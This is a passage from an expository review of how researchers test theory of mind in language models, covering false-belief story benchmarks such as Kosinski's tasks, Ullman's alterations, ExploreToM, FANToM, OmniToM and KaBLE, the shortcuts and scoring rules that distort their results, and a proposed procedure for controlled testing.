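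I would count this as a failure of theory of mind if it happened only with people, because knowing that someone who missed an event won't know about it is a basic part of reasoning about beliefs. But the model might be bad at picking out relevant sentences in general. We could test this by labeling each sentence with the security cameras that recorded the event and asking where the object is according to one camera's footage. If the model did as badly with cameras as with people, its problem would probably be with selecting information in general. If it did well with cameras and badly with people, like the autistic children who passed the photograph task, we would have much better evidence of a problem with beliefs.

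The test that found GPT-3's 35-point gap on ToMi included fact questions and a corrected answer key, but no comparison of this kind. The gap shows that GPT-3 usually failed to work out what characters believed in those stories, but not why. Even a gap that remained after every control would concern only one kind of reasoning about minds. The two-year-olds in O'Neill's study, for example, were well below the age at which children pass false-belief tests, but they still took account of whether a parent had seen the toy.

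## Checking whether right belief answers come from shortcuts

A model can also get belief questions right without reasoning about beliefs. The classic stories follow a few set patterns, and a model trained on many of them could learn which answer usually comes next. This possibility became important in early 2023, when Kosinski (2023) reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that newer versions of GPT-3 solved most of a set of false-belief tasks. Only months earlier, Sap and colleagues had published scores of 55–60% for GPT-3.

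### Kosinski's forty tasks

A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the stories for 40 tasks in August 2021, so they could not have been in the models' training data. Half are about something that changes while a character is away, as in the Sally–Anne test, and half are about containers with the wrong label. In one of the label stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. The model has to complete one sentence about what Sam finds when she opens the bag (popcorn) and another about what she believes is in it (chocolate).

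At first, every story involved a false belief, so a model that always repeated the label would have passed the stories about containers. After criticism from reviewers and others, Kosinski added three true-belief versions of each story. In one story, for example, Sam looks inside the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains and she believes him. Kosinski also wrote reversed copies of all four versions, so that in the false-belief story the bag contains chocolate and the label says "popcorn". Each task therefore has eight stories, each with a fact question and a belief question, and a model solves the task only if it answers all 16 questions correctly.

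Someone guessing between two answers to each question would solve about one task in 65,000 (2¹⁶). Requiring all 16 answers to be right also penalizes models that make occasional mistakes. If errors fell at random, a model with 98% of its answers right would solve about 72% of the tasks (0.98¹⁶), and one with 90% right would solve about 19%.

The scores in the last column below come from the published paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), except the 5%, which comes from Kosinski's final preprint.

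| Model | Tasks solved, first version | Tasks solved, with true-belief controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 (November 2022) | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | – | 20% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 95% | 75% |

Kosinski also reworded the original stories, which by itself lowered davinci-003's score from 90% to 60%. Adding the controls lowered it to 20%, so in two-thirds of the tasks where davinci-003 handled the false belief correctly, it made at least one mistake when the character knew the truth. GPT-4 did much better, solving 90% of the container tasks and 60% of the others, or 75% overall. Kosinski compares this score with the performance of six-year-olds in 178 earlier studies. Most of those studies used more lenient scoring, so the comparison probably understates how well GPT-4 did.

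Kosinski thinks GPT-4 may have solved some tasks by tracking what the characters believed, an ability that could have emerged as a byproduct of learning to predict text. The controls support this to some extent, since a single habit can't produce the right answers to all eight stories. The 0.98 correlation between models' scores on the two kinds of task, which Kosinski takes as a sign of one underlying ability, is weaker evidence. Scores on almost any two tests would be correlated across models that range from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and at least five of the 11 models scored zero on both.

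### The transparent bag

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to the first version of Kosinski's paper by changing small details in two of the stories. In one altered story, the popcorn bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't mislead her. But GPT-3.5 (the davinci-003 model in the table above) still gave a 95% probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate.

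In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work, and then John comes back. Ullman made four changes to each story and asked two questions about each version. The second question was what Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted with the bag, in her story, and where the character will look for the cat in John's.

| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability when asked what the character believes | Probability on the second question |
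|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | first container | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box | basket | 97% | 74% |
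| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | basket | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% | 54% |

Ullman argues that these changes shouldn't matter to anyone who understands how people come to believe things. But a model that has learned a pattern such as "a character who reads a false label believes it" gives the original answer, because the altered story still looks like the original. Ullman compares this to a machine that answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly but completely fails on 213 × 261. We would suspect that the machine had memorized the easy answers, not that it was 99% of the way to multiplying.

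The comparison is a good one, but it works only if the failure is complete. A child who gets 5 × 5 right and 213 × 261 wrong may understand multiplication and still lose track of the digits. GPT-3.5 didn't fail completely. In the story with the transparent bag, it correctly gave popcorn the higher probability when asked what Sam loves eating. Ullman had first reported an error there too, and traced it to an extra space before "Sam finds the bag". An answer that depends on a stray space isn't good evidence of whether a model understands Sam.

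Kosinski objected that eight altered stories based on two tasks cannot show how often a model fails, and that a model may fail for another reason, such as not understanding transparency. Both objections are reasonable, but davinci-003's score fell to 20% in Kosinski's own revised test, which uses all 40 tasks, and this supports Ullman's suspicion about that model. GPT-4's smaller fall is easier to reconcile with Kosinski's view.

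A model could also pass Ullman's altered stories by ignoring beliefs and always naming the bag's real contents or the cat's real location. That is the right answer in nearly all of them, and even when Sam can't read, popcorn is the better of the two answers. The altered stories are therefore informative only alongside the originals, which such a model would fail.

### More stories and more models

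Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, extended Ullman's alterations to as many of Kosinski's stories as they could. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner. They ran the experiments in 2023, so the results describe models of that time.

The scores are for belief questions about stories in which someone moves an object. A dash means the paper shows that score only in a graph.

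| Story | GPT-3 davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original false belief | – | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | – | 83% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 94% | 69% |
| The object is *on* the containers | 71% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 67% | 0% |

GPT-4 did worse than the older model on all three alterations for which both have scores. This is probably because it had a stronger tendency to name the first location, which helps with the original stories but hurts with the altered ones, rather than because it understood less about what people can see. Some reasoning models show a similar tradeoff on ToMi. But a fixed habit of naming the first location can't explain scores of 83% and 69% in the second and third rows, so GPT-4 was using some of the information about what the characters knew. The percentages are imprecise because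 there were only 73 stories of this type altogether.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the tendency. People rarely write down the obvious, so a story may be unlikely to continue with someone correctly seeing what is in front of them. Instruction tuning may also teach models to assume that every detail in a prompt matters, even a label the character can't read.

The researchers also compared Kosinski's original stories about moved objects with 30 stories from ToMi, after rewording ToMi's questions as sentences to complete. Excluding second-order questions, GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories and 52% on ToMi's, while davinci-003 scored 87% and 21%. ToMi varies the order of events, and its characters sometimes see the object being moved. The ToMi scores are probably the share of stories with every answer right, since GPT-4 got 70% of individual ToMi questions right in the same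 paper. In that case, if Kosinski's stories had fewer questions each, the comparison would make the models look worse on ToMi than they were.

The researchers gave 15 models six tests of social reasoning and compared their scores with a baseline of always choosing the most common answer. On a set of short episodes about moving triangles and circles, the best model scored 96%, against 52% for the baseline. In a test about tactless remarks, where a model had to get every question about a story right, the best model scored 27%, slightly below the baseline's 30%. The researchers concluded that the models had some of the abilities involved in theory of mind, but not robustly.

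That is a fair summary of the scores. They go further and say that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have theory of mind in general, but by that standard many people wouldn't have it either.

### What the altered stories measure

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested people as well as models on Ullman's alterations. They first found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B made almost no errors on standard false-belief stories, including new ones with the same structure. They then altered three stories in each of the four ways Ullman had changed stories about a moved object. The GPT models did badly, as expected, but the 757 people in this part of the study also failed half of the alterations.

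In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the researchers explain that people did badly when the character could learn the truth only after coming back into the room, as with the transparent containers and the cat on the box. People did better when the character knew the truth before returning, because he had heard about the move or had made it himself.

The questions may partly explain this. If the cat is in a transparent box, John will see it when he comes home. But a reader might take "Where will John look for the cat?" to mean where he will go first, before he has looked around. Ullman's stories encourage this reading by keeping the original sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. People who took the question this way could understand John well and still give the "wrong" answer.

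So a model's failure on those two alterations is weak evidence that it lacks theory of mind. This reasoning doesn't apply to the story in which Mark moves the cat and the model is asked where Mark thinks it is. It also doesn't apply to the popcorn bag story, because Strachan and colleagues altered only stories about moved objects.

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at stories like the one about the popcorn bag. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers thought the model might be missing a step, such as realizing that Anna can see the ice cream. They stated one possible missing step at a time and checked whether the score improved. They used 14 stories and collected 20 answers to each version.

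| What the story says | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, so Kosinski's suggestion about transparency probably doesn't explain the failure, at least for GPT-4. Saying that Anna recognizes the contents raised the score from 20% to 90%, while saying that she recognizes the label raised it only to 27%. The two sentences are about equally long and both mention recognition, so GPT-4 was responding to what Anna recognized. A model that repeated the label whenever a story looked familiar wouldn't show this difference.

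Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns but misses common-sense inferences, such as that someone who sees an object will recognize it. That seems right, but these misses still count against GPT-4, because working out what someone knows from what they can see is a central part of theory of mind. The most helpful sentence supplied that inference. GPT-4's ability was real but limited, since it was much better at using a fact about what Anna knew than at working it out. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the same help.

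### Stories selected because a model fails

In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) built ExploreToM, a program that automatically searches for stories a model gets wrong. In the most striking results, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0%. The method is designed to produce low scores, so these figures need to be interpreted with some care.

Like ToMi's generator, the program keeps a record of what is true and what each character believes, so it can work out the answers. It has many more events to choose from, such as characters carrying objects to another room, salting an apple, or passing on news in private or in public. Someone may also watch an event secretly, or be in the room but miss it because they are distracted by a phone. When a person checked 100 of the program's answers, 99 were right.

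The program builds a story three events at a time. At each stage it asks the target model questions about the unfinished story, then continues with the most promising candidates, which are those with the lowest value of

f(story) = model's accuracy so far + 0.1 × (share of sampled continuations that miss the requirements)

The requirements cover things like the number of characters and events. The first term steers the search toward stories the model is already getting wrong. This technique, A* search, is normally used to find the shortest route, and here a story counts as a shorter route when the model gives fewer right answers about it.

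The 9% and the 0% are each model's lowest of 18 scores, one for each combination of event types. GPT-4o's highest score was 77% and Llama's was 75%. Even a model that understood 95% of all possible stories would score badly on stories picked from the other 5%. The low scores therefore show that the program can find stories these models fail, but not how often the models would fail on stories that weren't selected this way.

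The researchers also drew 1,000 questions at random from the stories found for each model, this time including second-order questions. GPT-4o got 61% of its own set right and 68% of the set found for Llama. These scores are still low for stories where a person can work out the answer.

Much of ExploreToM's difficulty came from tracking events rather than from differences between people's beliefs. For roughly half of the questions, every character would give the same answer, so a model only has to keep track of what happened. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions where the answer depended on whom the question was about. Llama scored 31% and 49%. This is the reverse of the belief–fact gap that GPT-3 had on ToMi. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models were poor at tracking the state of the world, which reasoning about beliefs requires. ExploreToM's low scores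 are therefore weaker evidence about theory of mind than its name suggests.

### When the tests become training data

Once new test stories are published, they can end up in the training data of later models. Kosinski's stories were unpublished when the models he tested were trained, but they and Ullman's alterations have been online since 2023. Ullman foresaw this problem and declined to provide a systematic set of alterations, because models could learn from it to pass the tests without learning to reason about minds. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on test questions from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. They argue that without access to the training data, nobody can properly check a claim that theory of mind emerged by itself.

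A model may answer belief questions correctly because it memorized the exact text of the test or because it learned a general pattern from many similar stories. Memorization is fairly easy to rule out. Researchers can search the training data if it is public, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did for OLMo 2, or test the model on new stories. Strachan and colleagues found near-perfect scores on new false-belief stories, so the models didn't need to have seen those stories before. But the new stories kept the old plot, so a model that had learned the plot would have passed them too.

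ExploreToM shows directly how much practice can help. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 79,700 questions and answers from the program. Its score on ToMi rose from 68% to 95%, although ExploreToM's stories are not copies of ToMi's. On BigToM, another set of false-belief stories, its score rose from 75% to 81%. On FANToM, a test with long conversations, it stayed below 1%. The researchers attribute this to training the model only on short texts. Someone who saw only the ToMi score might think the model had learned to understand beliefs in general.

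### Reasoning models and new alterations

By January 2026, altered stories misled models much less often. de Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini on Ullman's alterations, using new stories in case the originals were in the models' training data. In one, a see-through shoe box contains toys but is labelled "nike shoes". Each alteration had one story, usually with two questions. The table gives the marks for answers and explanations, out of one per question.

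| Model | Labels and signs (8 questions) | Character hears about the move (2) | Transparent containers (2) | *On* instead of *in* (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

All the models did well on most of the alterations that GPT-3.5 had failed on, and Claude did better with reasoning than without. With reasoning off, it answered that a character who had put toys in a box and written the false label himself would believe the label. It corrected its answer when the researchers asked why. The researchers think reasoning helps models find an answer more reliably but doesn't give them a new kind of social understanding. The results fit this view, but there were too few stories to confirm it.

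Every model failed the last alteration, and only GPT-5 scored any points on the transparent containers. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require readers to picture the scene, which is easy for people and hard for a language model. But people failed the same two alterations in the earlier study, and the new versions are if anything less clear. In Ullman's story about the cat on the box, John looks around the room when he returns. In the new version, someone moves Adu's flower from a chest to a suitcase before he comes home, and the story doesn't say that he looks around, so it isn't obviously wrong to answer that he will look on the chest. The researchers didn't give the new stories to people, so we don't know how many would have agreed with the models.

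Claude's summary of its reasoning for that answer called the story "a classic false belief task" and then gave the classic answer, without considering whether Adu would see the flower when he came in. The researchers saw other models name the test too. This suggests the models sometimes recognize the type of story and apply its usual solution. It isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and a psychologist might recognize the test and still reason correctly about Adu.

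### A procedure for testing right answers

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's paper, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend following the example of researchers who study animals and young children. These researchers rule out simpler explanations one at a time and combine several kinds of evidence. The studies above suggest a fairly specific way to do this for false-belief stories.

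The first step is to write new stories and keep them private until the testing is over. Each story should come in several versions that differ in what the character can find out. Suppose Ines puts a letter in a closed drawer and Tom moves it to a closed cabinet.

| Version | What happens | Where Ines thinks the letter is |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Ines is out when Tom moves the letter | drawer |
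| True belief | Ines watches Tom move it | cabinet |
| Away but informed | Ines is out, but Tom phones to tell her where he has put it | cabinet |
| Present but unaware | Ines is in the room, but asleep | drawer |

The last version is important because the right belief answer matches reality in all of Ullman's alterations. ExploreToM's characters who miss events because they are looking at their phones serve the same purpose. Keeping the containers closed avoids doubt about what Ines sees when she comes in.

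The story should mention the drawer and the cabinet in random order, with each coming last equally often, so that a recency bias can't look like an understanding of beliefs. Every version also needs memory and reality questions. Before testing a model, researchers should give the stories to people and drop or rewrite any that people disagree about. Strachan and colleagues used about 50 people per story.

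One story per version is not enough. With 50 different stories, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 4 points, which is small enough to distinguish good performance from guessing. Kosinski's all-or-nothing rule prevents lucky passes, but a single total doesn't show which version the model answered wrongly. It helps to report the score for each version as well as the share of stories for which the model got everything right.

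If the model does well on the fact questions, the pattern of its belief scores narrows down the explanation.

| False belief | True belief | Away but informed | Present but unaware | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | high | low | The model names the letter's real location |
| high | low | low | high | The model names the letter's first location |
| high | high | low | low | The model checks only whether Ines was in the room |
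| high | high | high | high | The model takes account of what Ines knows, or uses a more complicated shortcut |

The third row matches the exit rule described earlier for ToMi, which ordinary true-belief stories can't reveal. Scores near 50% in every column suggest guessing. If the model does badly on only one of the altered versions, researchers can follow Pi and colleagues and state the missing step outright, for example by adding that Ines doesn't notice Tom while she is asleep. If the score then rises, the model was probably failing to make that inference. For a reasoning model, they can also check whether it does worse on altered stories when it calls them a false-belief test in its working.

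High scores in every column would be good evidence against the simple shortcuts, but a model could still have learned separate rules for absence, phone calls and sleep. Researchers can test this by adding ways for a character to find out that are unlikely to have appeared in similar stories, such as Ines noticing that the dust on the cabinet handle is gone. The more of these a model handles correctly, the less plausible it is that the model relies on a list of separate rules. Answers alone can't show what computation produced them, so Sahin and colleagues, among others, have looked for evidence inside the models.

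## Testing beliefs in conversations and in what users say about themselves

In most of the stories so far, a character's belief depends on a single event, and the character has no connection to the person asking about it. Researchers have also tested models on conversations that people leave and rejoin, where each person's knowledge depends on what the others said while that person was present. In another test, a user states a false belief of their own and then asks the model what the user believes.

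### Turning one fact into a set of questions

*FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests models with about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations. An early GPT-3.5 model (davinci-003) wrote the conversations, which are small talk about subjects like pets or retirement. Someone leaves to get a coffee, the others keep talking, and the person comes back without hearing what they missed. GPT-4 identified the missed information and wrote a fact question about it. Paid workers checked the answers to the belief questions, and the researchers removed the roughly 9% of question sets that the workers marked as wrong.

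In one conversation, Linda tells David and Sally about her golden retriever while Kailey is out of the room.

| Type | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | What is the breed of Linda's dog? | golden retriever |
| Belief, free answer | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Kailey doesn't know |
| Belief, two choices | The same question, with "golden retriever" and "doesn't know" as options | Kailey doesn't know |
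| Who could answer, list | Who knows the correct answer to the fact question? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Who could answer, yes or no | Does David know the correct answer? | yes |
| Who has the information, list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Who has the information, yes or no | Does Sally know this? | yes |

The yes-or-no questions cover everyone in the conversation. Kim and colleagues argue that all the questions except the first require the same reasoning about who is aware of the information. They call a model's success "illusory" theory of mind if it gets some of these questions right and others wrong.

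Kailey has no belief about the dog's breed, whereas Sally in the Sally–Anne test has a definite belief about the marble, so a model has to recognize ignorance as well as error. The model also has more to read, since a full conversation has over 500 words on average, compared with fewer than 30 in a ToMi story.

### Fact scores beside belief scores

Models answered the fact questions in their own words, and the researchers scored each answer by how many words it shared with a reference answer. Precision P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, and the score is

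F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "Linda has a golden retriever" and the model answers "golden retriever", then with every word counted, precision is 1, recall is 2/5, and F1 is 0.57, although the answer is correct. A fact score of 60 therefore doesn't mean the model got 40% of the facts wrong, and subtracting a belief score from it wouldn't give a meaningful belief–fact gap.

The table shows results for the short version of each conversation, which contains only the part around the person's absence. All figures except the fact scores are percentages of correct answers. The whole-set score leaves out free-form answers about beliefs.

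| | Facts (F1) | Belief, two choices | List who could answer | List who has the information | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| GPT-3.5 davinci-003 | 60.9 | 17.7 | 56.3 | 33.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 59.8 | 53.5 | 40.0 | 43.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 77.6 | 39.0 | 34.7 | 18.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 62.9 | 73.3 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 12.3 |
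| GPT-4 (June 2023), reasoning step by step | 54.3 | 80.6 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 26.6 |
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on FANToM | 49.3 | 93.4 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 53.7 |

The March version of GPT-4 had the best fact score but did worse than chance (50%) on the two-choice belief questions. Davinci-003 scored even lower, at 17.7%. Scores this low suggest that these models tended to choose the answer containing the information Kailey missed, as if she had heard everything. But Kim and colleagues deliberately wrote the wrong answers to share more words with the conversation, so a preference for words from the conversation would also produce low scores.

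The right choice is always the one based on less information. A model that had learned to choose the less informed answer, such as "doesn't know", would score 100% without following the conversation. Flan-T5-XL's 93.4% is less impressive than it looks because the model could have learned this shortcut when the researchers trained it on other FANToM conversations. The lists make the shortcut less effective because they include people who do know. Percept-FANToM, described earlier, adds true beliefs.

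The human scores come from 11 computer science graduate students, who answered questions for 32 sets in all. They did not answer the fact questions, so FANToM does not show whether people have a belief–fact gap on these conversations.

### How whole-set scoring lowers a total

GPT-4's score fell from 73.3% on two-choice belief questions to 12.3% when it had to answer every question in a set correctly. Much of this fall comes simply from requiring many correct answers at once, as it did when Kosinski required all 16 answers in a task to be right. FANToM has about 12 questions for each fact, not counting the fact questions and the free-answer questions. The table shows how often a model would get all 12 right if its errors were independent.

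| Accuracy on each question | Whole sets right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 98% | 78% |
| 99% | 89% |

Real errors are not independent, and the questions aren't equally hard. GPT-4 was right on every question about who could answer in 28.6% of sets, and on every question about who had the information in 29.0%. If these results were independent of each other and of the belief questions, we would expect it to get at most 0.733 × 0.286 × 0.290 = 6% of whole sets right. Its actual score was twice as high, so its right answers tended to occur together.

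The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair. The students skipped the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant after the lists, so they had fewer chances to make a mistake. But this can't explain the difference, because GPT-4 scored only 36.4% on one of the lists, so it could not have scored higher even if we counted only the types of question that the students answered.

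Kim and colleagues are only partly right to call the list questions prerequisites for the belief question, because a model can work out that Kailey doesn't know the breed without knowing whether Sally was there. A fairer measure of consistency is whether the model answers every question about one particular character correctly. GPT-4 did this 53% of the time, or 59% when it reasoned step by step. Its understanding of individual characters was therefore unreliable, but much better than a reader would infer from a score of 12%.

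Strict scoring lowers results on other subjects too. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% under standard scoring but 50.9% under a stricter rule called Complete Answer scoring, and GPT-5 dropped from 84.9% to 46.5%. A large drop under strict scoring is therefore not enough to show a problem with theory of mind.

Extra text made FANToM harder. GPT-4's whole-set score fell from 12.3% on the short conversations to 4.5% on the full ones. When the researchers retested the same named version on the short conversations in October 2023, its score had dropped from 12.3% to 4.1%, so scores need to be reported with the date of the test.

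De Haan and colleagues compared published scores and found that reasoning models had their largest lead over other models on FANToM. They attribute this to the requirement to get every answer in a set right. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since an improvement from 90% to 98% on each question would raise the whole-set score from 28% to 78%. But the scores came from an earlier study and don't cover the newest models.

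Recent papers also use different parts of FANToM. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) uses only the two-choice belief questions. Guessing earns 50% on these but would almost never get every question in a set right. A 2026 score of 80% on the belief questions would be no better than GPT-4's in 2023, but 80% on whole sets would be a large improvement.

### Listing every character's beliefs

FANToM asks about one piece of information at a time. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) instead had models read a story and write out all of each character's relevant beliefs. A model first listed the facts of the story, then each character's beliefs about the world, and finally their beliefs about each other's beliefs. The 895 short stories come from an existing collection, ToMBench, and include hints, persuasion and tactless remarks as well as false beliefs.

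GPT-5 matched each model's list against a reference list, and the researchers calculated F1 from the matches. P is the share of the model's statements that match the reference, and R is the share of reference statements the model found. The last column shows the models' accuracy on ToMBench's ordinary questions about the same stories.

| Model | Story facts (F1) | Beliefs about the world (F1) | Beliefs about beliefs (F1) | Ordinary questions |
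|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 | 80.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.1 | 48.0 | 48.9 | 54.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.1 | 42.3 | 50.0 | 71.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 78.9 | 38.8 | 45.1 | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.4 | 46.0 | 48.4 | 71.3% |

All nine models in this part of the study scored higher on questions about facts than on questions about characters' beliefs about the world, by 9 to 44 points. Both kinds of question are scored the same way, so the comparison is more direct than FANToM's. Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that models can find what happened but have difficulty working out who knows it.

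That may be right, but listing beliefs also requires choosing which ones to include, a choice that listing facts mostly avoids. In one story, Xiao Hong wants the bigger office that her colleague Xiao Li occupies. Xiao Hong presumably believes that the office is bigger, that Xiao Li is in it, that they are colleagues, and many other things. A model could understand all of this but list different beliefs from the ones in the reference. Some of the gap may therefore reflect different choices about which beliefs to list.

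The reference lists are imperfect too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, and its lists scored only 72.9 on 21 stories that people had annotated. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 as the judge raised the compared models' scores by 14–19 points, although GPT-5 agreed more often with human judges. Gemini's overall score of 61.6 is therefore hard to interpret by itself.

The researchers reduced the problem of what to list by giving models the reference statements and asking them to label each one. One label showed whether the information was private, shared or public. The ten models in this part got 56–75% of these labels right, while always choosing the most common label would get 50% right. They did better, at 72–97%, on a label for how many levels of belief a statement involved, such as a plain fact, a belief about the world or a belief about someone else's belief. This fits the researchers' conclusion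 better than the lists do, though the reference labels also came from Claude.

A model's belief list and its answers to ordinary questions didn't always agree. Gemma 3 27B had the second-best list score but the lowest accuracy on the questions. Sometimes a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened in their absence. The model wrote the list separately, so it may not have used the same mistaken belief when answering the questions. But the correct answers alone wouldn't have shown that the model could make this mistake about the story.

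### When the user's own belief is false

In FANToM and OmniToM, a model has to infer what someone believes. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a test, KaBLE, that states the belief outright and then asks about it. KaBLE starts with 500 true statements on subjects such as history, medicine and mathematics, and 500 false versions with altered details. Putting each statement, p, into 13 kinds of question gives 13,000 questions. Six of the 13 kinds show the main comparisons.

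| Question | Accepted if p is true | Accepted if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that p? | yes | no or undeterminable |
| I believe that p. Is it true that p? | yes | no or undeterminable |
| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | yes | yes |
| I believe that p. Do I really believe that p? | yes or undeterminable | yes or undeterminable |
| James believes that p. Does James believe that p? | yes | yes |
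| James believes that p, but Mary doesn't. Does James believe it? | yes | yes |

A model can answer the third question by repeating the first sentence. It doesn't have to remember who was in a room, so a wrong answer can't come from losing track of a story. The test compares a belief with the model's own information about the world, rather than with events in a story.

In the 2024 results, Suzgun and colleagues found that models confirmed the user's belief 92.1% of the time when it was true, but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. They confirmed false beliefs held by James or Mary 80.7% of the time. The published version appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in November 2025 and covers 24 models, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1. The table combines figures from Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*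 (2025), and Dolan's article, *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* (2025). In the table, "newer" means GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

| Question | Models | p is true | p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that p? | Older, average | 84.8% | 71.5% |
| Is it true that p? | Newer, average | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| Do I believe that p? | GPT-4o | 98.2% | 64.4% |
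| Do I believe that p? | DeepSeek R1 | over 90% | 14.4% |
| Do I believe that p? | Newer, average | – | 62.6% |
| Does James (or Mary) believe that p? | Newer, average | – | 95% |

For false statements, the newer models therefore scored about 29 points lower on the belief question than on the fact question when the belief was the user's. When it was James's or Mary's, they scored slightly higher on the belief question. Guessing among the three answers would be right 67% of the time on the fact question, where two answers count as correct, and 33% of the time on the belief question. Correcting for this difference still leaves a gap for users of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

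Newer models had trouble mainly with false beliefs that users reported about themselves. If these models couldn't separate what someone believes from what is true, they would also have trouble with James, but according to Nature Asia, their accuracy fell by only 1.6% when James's or Mary's belief was false, compared with 15.5% for older models. The title of the published paper, which says that language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact, is therefore too broad for the newer models' results on beliefs.

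### Failing to represent a belief or correcting it

James Zou, the study's senior author, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). Zou tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks it what percentage he believes they use. ChatGPT asks for clarification and explains that the 10% figure is a myth. Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user.

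The model may also have registered the belief but responded with a correction. Developers train models to be accurate, and a user who asks about a myth usually benefits from learning that it is one. According to Dolan, the researchers suggest that this training has given models a "corrective" bias.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested these explanations on ten open models, including four from the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family. They repeated KaBLE's question "Do I believe that p?" and then added a reminder that the model's job was to answer the question about the user's stated belief, not to check facts.

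| Model | True belief | False belief | False belief, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |
| **Average of all ten** | 89% | 62% | 93% |

Some models from 2026 still have the original weakness. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B had little difficulty, while a newer Qwen model did much worse. Averaged over the verbs "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false beliefs was 48% with no added instruction, 81% with the reminder, and 37% with an instruction to check facts. The improvement with the reminder suggests that the models had some record of what the user believed.

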